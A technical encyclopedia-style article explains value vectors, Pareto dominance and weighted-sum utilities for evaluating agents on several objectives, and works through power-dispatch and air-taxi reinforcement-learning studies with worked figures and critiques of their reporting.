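# Value vectors: measuring an agent on several objectives at once

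## What a value vector is and how agents are compared with one

A value vector is a list of numbers that records how an agent did on each of several things its designers or users care about. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as the controller of a power plant, a learned program that drives a truck, or a language model with access to tools. Each thing measured is called an objective and has a unit and a direction in which it is better. For example, fuel cost is measured in dollars and should be low, while accuracy is measured in percent and should be high. "Value" here means a measured quantity, not a moral value, although some of the quantities, such as harm to bystanders, matter morally.

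Value vectors belong to multi-objective decision making, a field that overlaps with planning, game theory and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Usually the designer gives it a single number, the reward, after each action, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) uses a water reservoir to show that this number may have to combine several results. The operator wants to generate electricity and supply farms with water, but a fuller reservoir raises the risk of a flood. A value vector records each of these results as a separate number.

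### The 2021 proposal

Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, proposed value vectors as a way to deal with trustworthiness. They wrote the paper for the first Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop and started from the ethics guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including safety and transparency. Mannion and colleagues regard these requirements as incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit, and note that they often conflict. For example, a designer may have to give up some accuracy to get a system whose workings people can follow.

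Mannion and colleagues suggest measuring every quantity of interest after an agent has performed a task and arranging the results in a vector. For electricity generation, the vector might be [fuel_cost, emissions, noise, safety]. Fuel cost is a primary objective, part of the task itself, while safety is a trustworthiness requirement, a demand on the agent beyond its main task. They argue that putting both in the same vector lets a designer evaluate an agent's primary goals and trustworthiness together, and lets the agent optimise for both together. They add that keeping the numbers separate makes the problem and the solution easier for people to understand, which should help with accountability and human oversight.

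The paper argues for these points but contains no experiment, and its electricity vector lists four objectives without figures. It opens by claiming that an explicitly multi-objective approach is "the correct way to ensure trustworthiness in AI systems". A vector can't ensure trustworthiness by itself, since a dangerous power plant has a value vector too. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a poor safety figure is harder to overlook when it is listed separately than when it is added into a total.

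### From rewards to a value vector

The rule by which an agent picks its actions is its policy. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state, where a state is the situation the agent finds itself in. Suppose a plant's controller sets the output every hour. At the end of the hour it receives a reward vector, a list of signals with one for each objective, such as the dollars it spent on fuel and the tonnes it emitted. The sum of these vectors over a run is the run's value vector. In the definition that Hayes and colleagues give, the value vector of a policy $\pi$ is

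$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbf{r}_{1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_{2} + \gamma^{2}\,\mathbf{r}_{3} + \dots \;\middle|\; \pi, \mu\right]$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{r}_{1}$ is the reward vector at the first step, $\mathbf{r}_{2}$ is the one at the second, and so on, while $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible runs. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later steps count for less. If a plant emits 10 tonnes an hour for three hours and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the discounted sum is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 tonnes. Each objective has its own sum, so a vector with four components requires four. Researchers still use the definition in this form, for instance in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026).

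Discounting suits a process with no fixed end, because it keeps an infinite sum finite. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) notes that a plain sum is the usual choice for a task that stops after a set number of steps. In the example, that sum is 30 tonnes. A regulator or a buyer would also recognise this figure, because meters show undiscounted tonnes.

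The term "value vector" can mean either the list of results from a single run or the list of results expected on average over many runs. Mannion and colleagues mean the first when they speak of measuring an agent after it has performed a task, while the formula defines the second. The two may be close for fuel cost, because one ordinary week is much like the next, but they are far apart for safety. A run either has an incident or does not, so a 0.2 percent chance of an incident can only show up over many runs. A plant with that risk averages one incident in 500 runs, yet it has better than one chance in three of getting through 500 runs without any.

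Some quantities fit the sum better than others. Dollars and tonnes add up from hour to hour. For events, Mannion and colleagues suggest a signal of 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. The plain sum of that signal, averaged over runs, is the expected number of events per run, which equals the chance of an event if a run can have at most one. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, so two hours of noise at 55 decibels do not make 110. A designer who wants noise in the sum has to count something that adds up, such as hours above a legal limit.

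### Dominance and the Pareto front

The table gives invented figures for three power plants, each controlled by a different agent, over the same period. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Plant | Fuel cost (thousand dollars) | Emissions (tonnes) | Noise (decibels) | Chance of an incident (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 300 | 55 | 0.2 |
| B | 46 | 180 | 50 | 0.1 |
| C | 47 | 310 | 60 | 0.3 |

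Plant C costs more than A, emits more, makes more noise and carries a higher risk. The same is true of C against B. Nobody who wants less of all four quantities has a reason to pick C, however much or little weight they put on each. A and B both dominate C. One vector dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. When lower numbers are better, this means

$$\mathbf{v} \text{ dominates } \mathbf{v}' \iff v_i \le v'_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } v_j < v'_j \text{ for at least one } j$$

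Most papers reverse the inequalities because they use rewards, where more is better. Negating a cost converts one form into the other. Dominance is often called Pareto dominance, and Roijers and colleagues credit the idea to an 1896 work by the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Mannion and colleagues describe it a little more loosely, calling an agent the clear winner if it is superior on all objectives. An agent that ties on one objective would not be a clear winner in this sense, but it can still dominate.

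The Pareto front is the set of achievable vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. Among the three plants, A and B make up the front. A test covers only the candidates that somebody has built, so it may miss achievable vectors that dominate these two. A fourth plant with the vector (40, 180, 50, 0.1), for example, would match A on cost and B on everything else, and it would dominate both.

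Comparing agents by dominance also treats the figures as exact. C costs only one thousand dollars more than B and emits only ten tonnes more than A. If the figures were averages over a few weeks of operation, either gap could disappear with more data, so the conclusion about C would be less certain than it appears from the table.

Dominance does not rank A against B, because each is better on at least one objective. A costs six thousand dollars less, while B emits 120 tonnes less, is 5 decibels quieter and has half the risk of an incident. B is better on three of the four objectives, but counting them treats every objective and every margin as equal, and a buyer short of money may care more about the six thousand dollars than about the other three differences combined. Mathematicians call dominance a partial ordering because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Single numbers can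 always be ranked, since any two are either equal or one is larger.

The more objectives a vector has, the more pairs go unranked. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, give a short argument for this. Take two random vectors with $m$ objectives, and assume that the objectives are independent and that ties do not occur. On each objective either vector is equally likely to be ahead. One of them dominates only if it is ahead on all $m$, which has probability $(1/2)^m$, and since either vector could be the lucky one, the chance doubles to

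$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{m} = \frac{1}{2^{\,m-1}}$$

If objectives are independent, dominance ranks half of all pairs with two objectives, one in eight with four, as in the electricity vector, and one in 128 with eight. Real objectives are rarely independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance is more common when objectives tend to improve together and less common when improving one tends to worsen another. In artificial test problems, they found that fewer than 5 percent of solutions were non-dominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 percent with twenty.

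This is a difficulty for the 2021 proposal because each trustworthiness requirement that a designer adds makes a clear winner less likely. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) reports the same difficulty with language models. Steinle took published results from two collections of trustworthiness tests and removed every model that another model dominated. In TrustLLM, which has six scores for each model, 11 of 21 models remained for a buyer to choose among. In DecodingTrust, which has eight, 7 of 8 remained. If the scores were independent, one would expect at most about seven of the TrustLLM models to drop out. Ten did, presumably because some models are weak in every area.

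### Utility functions and weighted sums

To choose between A and B, somebody has to state a preference. A utility function is a rule that turns a value vector into one number, so that any two vectors can be ranked. Hayes and colleagues require only that utility go up when a vector improves on one objective and gets worse on none. This condition rules out C under every acceptable utility function, so a designer can discard dominated agents before anyone has settled on a preference.

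The most common utility function is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation. It multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_m v_m$$

Each weight sets how much one unit of its objective counts, so the weights depend on the units of measurement. By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1, though only their ratios affect the ranking. When lower numbers are better, the agent with the smallest weighted sum ranks first.

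Suppose only cost and emissions counted, and emissions were priced at $p$ dollars a tonne. Plant A's bill would be 40,000 + 300$p$ and plant B's would be 46,000 + 180$p$. The bills are equal when 120$p$ = 6,000, so $p$ is 50 dollars a tonne. At 30 dollars A is cheaper, with a bill of 49,000 dollars against 51,400. At 80 dollars B is cheaper, with 60,400 against 64,000, although neither plant has changed. If noise and safety also counted, B would become the better choice at a lower emissions price, since it is better on both.

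Roijers and colleagues describe a case where this happens from day to day. A public transport system has to keep both travel times and pollution down, and the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price fluctuates. Replanning the whole system each morning may take too long. The operator can instead work out in advance a set of policies that includes the best one for any price, then pick from the set once the day's price is known.

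Steinle's data contain a similar reversal. With equal weights, Llama-2 came first and GPT-4 third. With extra weight on the three DecodingTrust scores for robustness (steadiness under unusual or hostile inputs), GPT-4 came first with 71.9, GPT-3.5 second with 71.8, and Llama-2 third. A claim that one of these models is more trustworthy therefore needs to include the weights used.

An agent can also fail to have the best weighted sum under any weights, even though no other agent dominates it. For example, an invented plant D costs 44 thousand dollars and emits 270 tonnes. If we again count only cost and emissions, D is cheaper than B and cleaner than A, so neither dominates it. But D's bill is lower than A's only when the price is above 133 dollars a tonne, and lower than B's only when the price is below about 22 dollars. No price satisfies both conditions, so D never has the lowest bill.

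The same effect probably explains a result that puzzled Steinle. After as many as 100 million random sets of weights, only 5 of the 11 non-dominated models in TrustLLM had come first, and only 4 of the 7 in DecodingTrust. Steinle expected that, with enough samples, every model on the front would win for some weights. Roijers and colleagues show that this need not happen, because the policies a weighted sum can select, which they call the convex hull, may be only part of the Pareto front.

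Mannion and colleagues suggest a different kind of utility function, in which an agent must keep the probability of a harmful event below an acceptable level before the other objectives count. If the chance of an incident is capped at 0.15 percent, plant A is ruled out whatever the price of emissions. With such rules, unlike with weighted sums, the result can also depend on whether one averages over runs before or after applying the rule.

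### Choosing an agent and training one

People use value vectors in two ways. One is to choose among finished agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine language models through nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. They recorded accuracy and cost over 21,730 runs. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the front for a given benchmark, and the most expensive model reached it on only one of the nine. Comparing agents on just two objectives therefore ruled out most of the models on average. Part of the reason is that Kapoor and colleagues drew the front as a convex hull, which leaves out cases like plant D. They justify this by noting that a user can get results in between those of two agents by mixing them, for instance by sending 30 percent of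 tasks to one and 70 percent to the other.

The choice among the remaining agents was a matter of preference. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30 percent, while o4-mini scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. The front also depended on the units. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the front for three of eight benchmarks, up from one. Prices can change while the agent stays the same, so a front in dollars goes out of date faster than a front in tokens.

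Accuracy and cost also leave a lot out. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while trying. A buyer who wants to distinguish these agents needs another component in the vector. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) similarly calls for benchmarks that measure several aspects of trust together, because a technique that improves privacy may reduce fairness, and a test of privacy alone would show only the improvement.

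The other use is training. The agent receives the reward vector at every step and learns a policy from it. If the designer already knows the weights and a weighted sum expresses the preference well, this is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the weights can move inside the sum:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbf{r}_{1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_{2} + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{1}) + \gamma\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{2}) + \dots\right]$$

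The designer can apply the weights at each step and give the agent a scalar reward, a single number that combines all the objectives. A safety threshold cannot be divided across steps in this way. For such cases, Mannion and colleagues recommend giving the agent the whole reward vector and letting it learn a policy that takes every objective into account. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise favours a vector where trade-offs between safety, fairness and efficiency should stay explicit. A vector is also useful when the weights are not yet known, because the agent can learn a range of trade-offs during training and the user can choose among them afterwards. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) takes this approach with safety, time and energy as the objectives.

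A measurement can be good enough for comparing agents but not for training one. A buyer can compare two plants on an incident rate that took years of records to establish, but a learning agent needs a signal during training. If only one run in 500 has an incident, the agent will see very few incidents to learn from.

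## Power stations: fuel cost and emissions

In *Multi-Objective Dynamic Dispatch Optimisation using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mannion, Mason and colleagues trained agents to schedule ten simulated generators over 24 hours, meeting demand while keeping fuel cost and emissions low. These are also the first two objectives in the electricity vector of the 2021 proposal, which Mannion led. Engineers call this scheduling task dynamic economic emissions dispatch. "Dispatch" means deciding how much power each generator should produce, and "dynamic" means that the schedule covers several hours, so a generator's output in one hour limits its output in the next.

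### Ten generators over one day

The generators and the demand come from a benchmark that the engineer M. Basu published in 2008. Demand rises from 1,036 megawatts in the first hour to 2,150 in the twelfth. For one generator in one hour, the fuel cost in dollars is

$$\text{cost} = a + bP + cP^{2} + \left|\,d\,\sin\{e\,(P^{\min} - P)\}\right|$$

Here $P$ is the generator's output in megawatts, $P^{\min}$ is its lowest allowed output, and the other letters are constants that differ between generators. The first three terms are a fixed cost, a cost per megawatt and a part that grows with the square of the output. The last term adds a ripple. *Adaptive grid based multi-objective Cauchy differential evolution* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2017), which studies the same ten generators, attributes the ripple to the sudden opening of a steam turbine's intake valve.

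The emissions are sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide, in pounds:

$$\text{emissions} = E\,\left(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 P + \alpha_2 P^{2} + \eta \exp(\delta P)\right)$$

The exponential term makes emissions climb steeply at high output. Since each generator has its own constants in both formulas, the cheapest way to share the load is not the cleanest. The scaling factor $E$, which Mannion and colleagues set to 10, has a large effect on how much emissions influence the agents' choices.

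Nine of the generators each have an agent that sets their output. The tenth, the slack generator, has no agent and supplies the remaining demand, including the power lost in transmission. Every generator has a minimum output, a maximum output and a ramp limit, which caps how much its output can change in an hour. An agent cannot choose an output that breaks its own generator's limits, but the agents' combined choices can push the slack generator past its limits, which adds a penalty of one million for each broken limit.

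*Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) describes the set-up at greater length. Each hour an agent observes the change in demand and its generator's previous output, then picks one of 101 output levels. It learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Training lasted 20,000 simulated days with a discount factor of 0.75, so a penalty eight hours ahead counted for a tenth of its size. The agents learned from this discounted value vector, but the researchers judged them on an undiscounted one, the plain daily totals in the published results.

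### Who gets the credit

With nine agents acting at once, a high fuel bill isn't enough to tell whose decision caused it. Mannion and colleagues compared four ways of assigning credit. Under the local reward, an agent receives only the cost and emissions of its own generator. Under the global reward, every agent receives the totals for all ten generators and the penalty. The difference reward is the global reward minus what the global reward would have been if the agent had kept its output from the hour before. Counterfactual as potential gives the agent the global reward plus a bonus or deduction based on how that hypothetical reward changes from one hour to the next.

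Bonuses of this last kind leave the Pareto front unchanged, as Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The bonuses can still change which policy the agents learn. In the dispatch problem, agents with the bonus learned faster at first than agents with the global reward alone, but finished with worse schedules.

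Every scheme had two versions, each with a different way of combining the signals into the single number a Q-learning agent needs. One used a weighted sum, with weights of 0.45 for cost, 0.55 for emissions and 1.0 for the penalty. The other multiplied the signals together, a method known as hypervolume scalarisation.

### The results as value vectors

The table gives each learning method's average daily results over 50 training runs. The first two rows are earlier results from search methods, which look for a good schedule for the whole day instead of learning to react hour by hour. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm that breeds new schedules from the best ones so far. PSO-AWL moves a swarm of candidate schedules towards good results and away from the worst.

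| Method | Fuel cost (million dollars) | Emissions (hundred thousand pounds) | Methods that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 2.5226 | 3.0994 | 0 |
| PSO-AWL | 2.5463 | 2.9455 | 0 |
| Difference, weighted sum | 2.6641 | 3.3255 | 2 |
| Difference, product | 2.6748 | 3.8980 | 3 |
| Global, product | 2.7607 | 3.9788 | 4 |
| Global, weighted sum | 2.7647 | 3.9098 | 4 |
| Counterfactual, weighted sum | 2.8777 | 7.4774 | 6 |
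| Counterfactual, product | 2.8919 | 9.6431 | 7 |
| Local, weighted sum | 4.1127 | 28.8266 | 8 |
| Local, product | 4.1149 | 17.6606 | 8 |

Only the two search methods are on the Pareto front. One method dominates the other in 42 of the 45 pairs, compared with about half expected if cost and emissions were independent. Most of the differences reflect how well the nine agents coordinate, and poor coordination raises both cost and emissions. The local agents are the extreme case. Each keeps its own cost and emissions low, receives no penalty signal and presumably leaves the slack generator to make up the shortfall at great expense.

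The two local versions are one of the three unranked pairs. The weighted-sum version costs 2,200 dollars less but emits over 1.1 million pounds more. A buyer would prefer it only if they valued avoiding a pound of emissions at less than a fifth of a cent. Dominance still doesn't rank the pair, because each version is better on one objective.

Chance variation in the averages can also hide a case of dominance. In 2018 Mannion and colleagues tried another scheme, which encouraged five generators to run high and four to run low. Compared with the plain global reward, it cut average emissions from 391,000 to 375,000 pounds but raised the average cost from 2.765 to 2.772 million dollars, so neither scheme dominates on these averages. However, the difference in emissions was larger than chance would be likely to produce, while the difference in cost was well within the range of chance (p = 0.40).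 A designer who treats the costs as equal would conclude that the new scheme dominates.

The best learning method does clearly worse than the search methods. Mannion and colleagues write that NSGA-II has 4.2 percent lower costs and 6.8 percent lower emissions than the difference reward with a weighted sum. The emissions figure agrees with their table, but the cost figure should be 5.3 percent, since the table gives 2.5226 for NSGA-II and 2.6641 for the difference reward. The 2018 paper repeats the error. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the NSGA-II figures are for a single chosen schedule, which Zhang and colleagues list as a "compromise result", while the figures for the learning methods are averages over 50 runs.

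Mannion and colleagues defend learning on other grounds, arguing that agents can adjust while the plant is running, for example after a breakdown. To test this, they made one randomly chosen generator fail halfway through training. The agents with the difference reward settled on a new stable schedule much sooner than the other learning agents. The search methods did not face the same failure, so the test does not show that learning has an advantage over them. The two-component vector also does not measure recovery from breakdowns, so a buyer who cares about it would need a third component, such as the extra cost in the days after a failure.

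### What the weights imply

NSGA-II costs 23,700 dollars less than PSO-AWL and emits 15,390 pounds more. The two are equally good at the emission price

$$p = \frac{2{,}546{,}300 - 2{,}522{,}600}{309{,}940 - 294{,}550} = \frac{23{,}700}{15{,}390} \approx 1.54 \text{ dollars a pound}$$

Below this price NSGA-II is the better choice, and above it PSO-AWL is.

Cost contributes over six times as much as emissions to the difference reward's weighted total, even though cost has a weight of 0.45 and emissions 0.55, because a day's operation runs to far more dollars than pounds. Using the published totals, the cost term is 0.45 × 2,664,100, or about 1.2 million, and the emissions term is 0.55 × 332,550, or about 183,000. The implied price of emissions is 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22 dollars a pound. That is below 1.54, so NSGA-II would win by about 4,900 dollars.

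The agents did not learn from these totals, however. For a different problem in the 2018 paper, Mannion and colleagues rescaled each signal to run from 0 to 1. For the dispatch problem they did not, and relied instead on the factor $E = 10$, which they chose to bring emissions to the same magnitude as cost. The price in training was therefore 12.2 dollars a pound. Emissions contributed about one and a half times as much as cost, and at this price PSO-AWL beats NSGA-II by about 164,000 dollars. The same two weights favour either schedule, depending on a factor of ten that a reader would not find in the weights or in the results. (The 2018 paper also halves all three weights, which changes nothing.)

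The penalty for breaking one limit adds a million to the weighted sum, the same amount as 2.2 million dollars of fuel. That is 83 percent of the daily fuel bill under the difference reward.

An engineer can state the price of emissions openly and still use a weighted sum. *Green Economic Load Dispatch* (2025) describes a common method, which multiplies emissions by a penalty factor and adds the result to the fuel cost. The factor is in dollars per pound, so anyone can compare it with a tax or the price of a permit. Another way to avoid the scaling problem is to multiply cost by emissions, because scaling either quantity by ten scales every product by ten and doesn't change the ranking. PSO-AWL has the lowest product on the published totals, but multiplying sets a trade-off between cost and emissions that nobody chose.

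Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 also sets a price on emissions. Zhang and colleagues computed 30 schedules along a front for the same benchmark. They scored each from 0 to 1 on cost and on emissions, with 1 for the best value on the front and 0 for the worst, then picked the schedule whose two scores came closest to a target of 0.75. Across their front, cost varies by 69,199 dollars and emissions by 11,865 pounds. With equal weights on the rescaled scores, a pound of emissions would be worth 5.83 dollars. If a better search extended the front at one end, this price would change even if people's preferences stayed the same.

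The schedule they picked costs 2,515,458 dollars and emits 299,748 pounds, so it dominates NSGA-II's schedule. PSO-AWL's schedule is still undominated because it emits less, but a buyer would now need to value avoiding emissions at more than 5.93 dollars a pound to choose it over the new one. The earlier threshold of 1.54 dollars depended on which schedules researchers had found by then.

### The missing operating limits

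A generator run outside its limits may wear out early or shut down, so limit violations are the closest thing to a safety measure in the 2016 study. The study penalized violations during training but omitted them from its results table, so a reader cannot tell whether a method achieved its totals within the limits.

The 2018 paper prints one complete schedule from the difference-reward agents, with a fuel cost of $2.6561 million and emissions of 316,740 pounds. In it, the slack generator runs at 137 megawatts in hour 1 and 127 in hour 23. Its output rises by 93 megawatts between hours 2 and 3 and drops by 125 between hours 21 and 22. Zhang and colleagues print four schedules for the same generators, some with wind farms added. In all four, the slack generator never runs below 150 megawatts, and its steepest hourly drop is exactly 80 megawatts.

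If 150 and 80 are the limits, as the pattern suggests, the 2018 schedule breaks them four times. At a million each, the penalties would add 4 million to the weighted sum from 2016, more than the 2.9 million from fuel and emissions together. Yet on the two published quantities, the schedule looks better than the average for its method. A third column with the number of broken limits per day would have shown whether the schedule broke them, and it would have been easy to add because the agents' reward already included the count.

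### Dispatch studies of 2025 and 2026

Cost and emissions are still the usual pair of objectives. *Dynamic economic emission dispatch of combined heat and power system* (Dong, 2025) uses them for plants that supply both heat and electricity. *Autonomous dynamic economic dispatch with limited fuel and renewable energy sources* (Mohamed, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of model to a system with wind and solar power whose conventional generators may run short of fuel.

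*Dual-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon Economic Dispatch in Wind-Integrated Microgrids* (2026) adds wasted wind power as a third quantity. One agent learns to reduce operating cost, the other learns to reduce emissions and wasted wind power, and the controller blends their actions. On a small test network, replacing a single learning agent with the pair cut the daily cost from 422,867 to 351,894 dollars, carbon emissions from 3,978 to 3,527 tonnes and wasted wind power from 1,657 to 1,404 megawatt-hours. The pair therefore dominates the single agent, but the test included no other methods.

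The three components overlap, however, because the operating cost includes a carbon charge that starts at 30 dollars a tonne. At that rate, the 451 tonnes saved account for about 13,500 of the 71,000 dollars saved. Putting separate weights on cost and emissions would therefore count the emissions reduction twice.

Other studies measure the security of the grid. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) trained an agent to prevent overloaded lines and improve damping, or how quickly oscillations in the grid die away after a disturbance. Poorly damped oscillations preceded the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and the operators' attempts to reduce them appear to have contributed to it.

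The researchers set the weights in the agent's scalar reward by hand. The reward falls by 25 points for each overloaded line, by half a point for each overload that would occur if one line failed, and by half a point for each megawatt by which the slack generator exceeds its limits. It also falls by 0.02 points for each megawatt of change in a generator's output, so the agent should accept up to 1,250 megawatts of such changes to relieve one overloaded line for one step. The reward rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point increase in the damping ratio.

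On 500 new test episodes, the agents averaged between 56.6 and 58.9 points, depending on the training run. Agents trained without the damping term averaged between 51.2 and 53.0. A policy that did nothing unless it detected an actual or potential overload averaged −7.2, mainly because the slack generator exceeded its limits. Papadopoulos and colleagues also publish the separate components of the score. The highest average penalties in any training run were 0.05 points per episode for actual overloads and 0.021 for potential ones. Dividing these by the weights gives one actual overload and 21 potential ones in 500 episodes, which an engineer can judge more easily than a score of 58.

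In all 20 cases that the researchers examined, the higher damping also let the grid withstand a simulated short circuit for longer under the new agent than under the policy that mostly did nothing. But the score includes neither fuel cost nor emissions. The charge for changing a generator's output depends on how many megawatts it changes by, whatever fuel the generator burns.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) keeps three objectives separate during training: the load on the lines, the frequency of switching and the distance from the grid's normal layout. It offers the operator a set of policies, which kept the grid running 24 percent longer on average than single-objective policies in tests with many line failures. These policies do not control how much the generators produce. *Implementation of Modified Effective Butterfly Optimizer* comes closer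 to combining the two kinds of measurement, since its objectives include fuel cost, emissions, power losses and voltage deviation. However, it optimises them mostly in pairs, such as cost with emissions or cost with voltage deviation.

None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 measures noise, and none puts fuel cost, emissions and a count of dangerous events into one vector. Work on wind farms, where neighbours can hear the turbines, does consider noise, but tends to treat it as a limit rather than a quantity to trade off, as in *Optimization of wind farm operation with a noise constraint* (2023). A limit protects neighbours from noise above the permitted level but gives the operator no reason to run more quietly than that.

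## Air taxis: noise, safe separation and energy

The power-station studies leave out noise, which is a central concern in research on air taxis, small electric aircraft that would carry passengers over cities at low altitude. Engineers call this kind of transport urban air mobility, or UAM. In January 2025, Murthy, Clarke and colleagues published *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (called the January study below), in which they trained agents to limit noise on the ground and keep aircraft apart by changing altitude. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (Murthy, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers later added energy use as a third objective and compared the three objectives in pairs.

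### The airspace and the agents

Both studies simulate the airspace over south Austin, Texas. Nineteen corridors connect ten take-off and landing sites, and aircraft can fly them in both directions at five altitudes, from 1,000 to 3,000 feet in steps of 500. In each run, 136 aircraft fly fixed routes between 28 pairs of sites, starting at the lowest altitude.

Every aircraft has its own agent, and all the agents use the same policy. An agent observes its altitude, its target altitude, whether it is changing level, its last action and, in the later study, how many times it has climbed. It also observes the relative altitude, horizontal distance and last action of neighbours within 2.5 kilometres. It can climb, descend or stay level, and it must finish one change of level before starting another. It does not control its speed or route.

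### From sound to a number

Few measurements exist for new electric aircraft, so Murthy and colleagues used noise data that NASA researchers had simulated for a design with four rotors. For an aircraft flying level at $z$ feet directly overhead, the noise of one flyover is

$$N = 88.09 + 3.21\,\log_{10} z - 2.62\,(\log_{10} z)^2$$

The result is a sound exposure level, which expresses all the sound energy of a flyover as if it occurred in one second. The table gives the formula's results for the five altitudes, along with the later study's average energy estimates. The third column gives the number of flyovers that together produce as much sound energy as one at 1,000 feet.

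| Altitude (feet) | Noise of one flyover (decibels) | Equivalent number of flyovers | Extra energy for the trip (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 71.9 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 70.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 68.7 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 67.5 | 4.6 | 20 |

Since decibels cannot simply be added, the noise of several aircraft takes one more step:

$$L = 10\,\log_{10}\left(\sum_i 10^{N_i/10}\right) - 35.56$$

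The formula converts each flyover's noise level back into sound energy, adds these up and converts the total into decibels. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* that subtracting 35.56 averages the total over the 3,600 seconds in an hour. Murthy and colleagues then subtract the area's background noise and call the result the noise increase.

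Ten flyovers an hour at 1,000 feet produce 48.6 decibels. Gao and colleagues put background noise at 45 decibels in a quiet suburb and 55 in an ordinary urban area, so the flyovers are 3.6 decibels above the first and 6.4 below the second. Calling the 3.6-decibel difference an "increase" is loose, because the aircraft add to the existing sound and total noise in the quiet suburb would rise by 5.2 decibels.

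Each agent trains not on this figure but on a noise signal that covers only its own aircraft, rescaled so that flying at 3,000 feet counts as 0 and flying at 1,000 feet as 1. The published formula lacks a minus sign and would reward loud flying, but the agents climb to avoid noise, so the signal must have been a penalty. The signal also excludes background noise, and an agent does not observe its own location, so it cannot learn to fly low over a busy road and high over a quiet suburb.

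### From near misses to a number

A loss of separation occurs when the straight-line distance between two aircraft falls below 150 metres. The altitude levels are 500 feet (152 metres) apart, so two aircraft flying level at different altitudes are always outside the limit, though sometimes by as little as 2 metres.

Other studies use different distance thresholds. Chen, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, class a horizontal distance below 150 metres as a near mid-air collision and record a milder event below 500 metres. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) sets the limit for a near mid-air collision at 100 metres. Counts of these events are therefore hard to compare across studies.

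Agents would see few losses of separation in training, so Murthy and colleagues penalise crowding instead. In the January study, each neighbour at the same altitude adds a penalty of 0.1 points at every time step, up to a maximum of 1. In the later study, the penalty for each neighbour decreases with distance, from 0.1 within 150 metres to zero at 2.5 kilometres.

Crowding occurs more often than loss of separation, so it gives a more frequent signal, but it measures something different. Two aircraft that fly a kilometre apart at the same altitude are penalised for the whole trip, even though they never lose separation. Murthy and colleagues counted losses of separation only when they tested the finished policies.

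### From climbing to energy

The January study left energy for future work. In the later study, Murthy and colleagues calculated the energy used in take-off, climb, cruise, descent and landing. Climbing takes about 154 kilowatts and level cruise about 40, so higher flights use more energy even though the thinner air reduces drag. On average, each extra 500 feet adds 5 percent to a trip's energy use. The increase varies widely with the length of the route. In the earlier Austin study by Gao and colleagues, cruising at 3,000 feet instead of 1,000 took 15 to 37 percent more energy.

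In training, the penalty for climbing one level is 0.05 points multiplied by the number of climbs so far. The penalty therefore grows with each climb, although in the energy model every 500 feet of climbing takes about the same energy. The tests record altitude changes as a stand-in for energy use.

| Objective | Signal in training | Figure in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Own noise, rescaled from 0 to 1 | Hourly noise of all aircraft relative to the background |
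| Separation | Crowding at the same altitude | Number of losses of separation |
| Energy | Charge for each climb (later study only) | Number of altitude changes |

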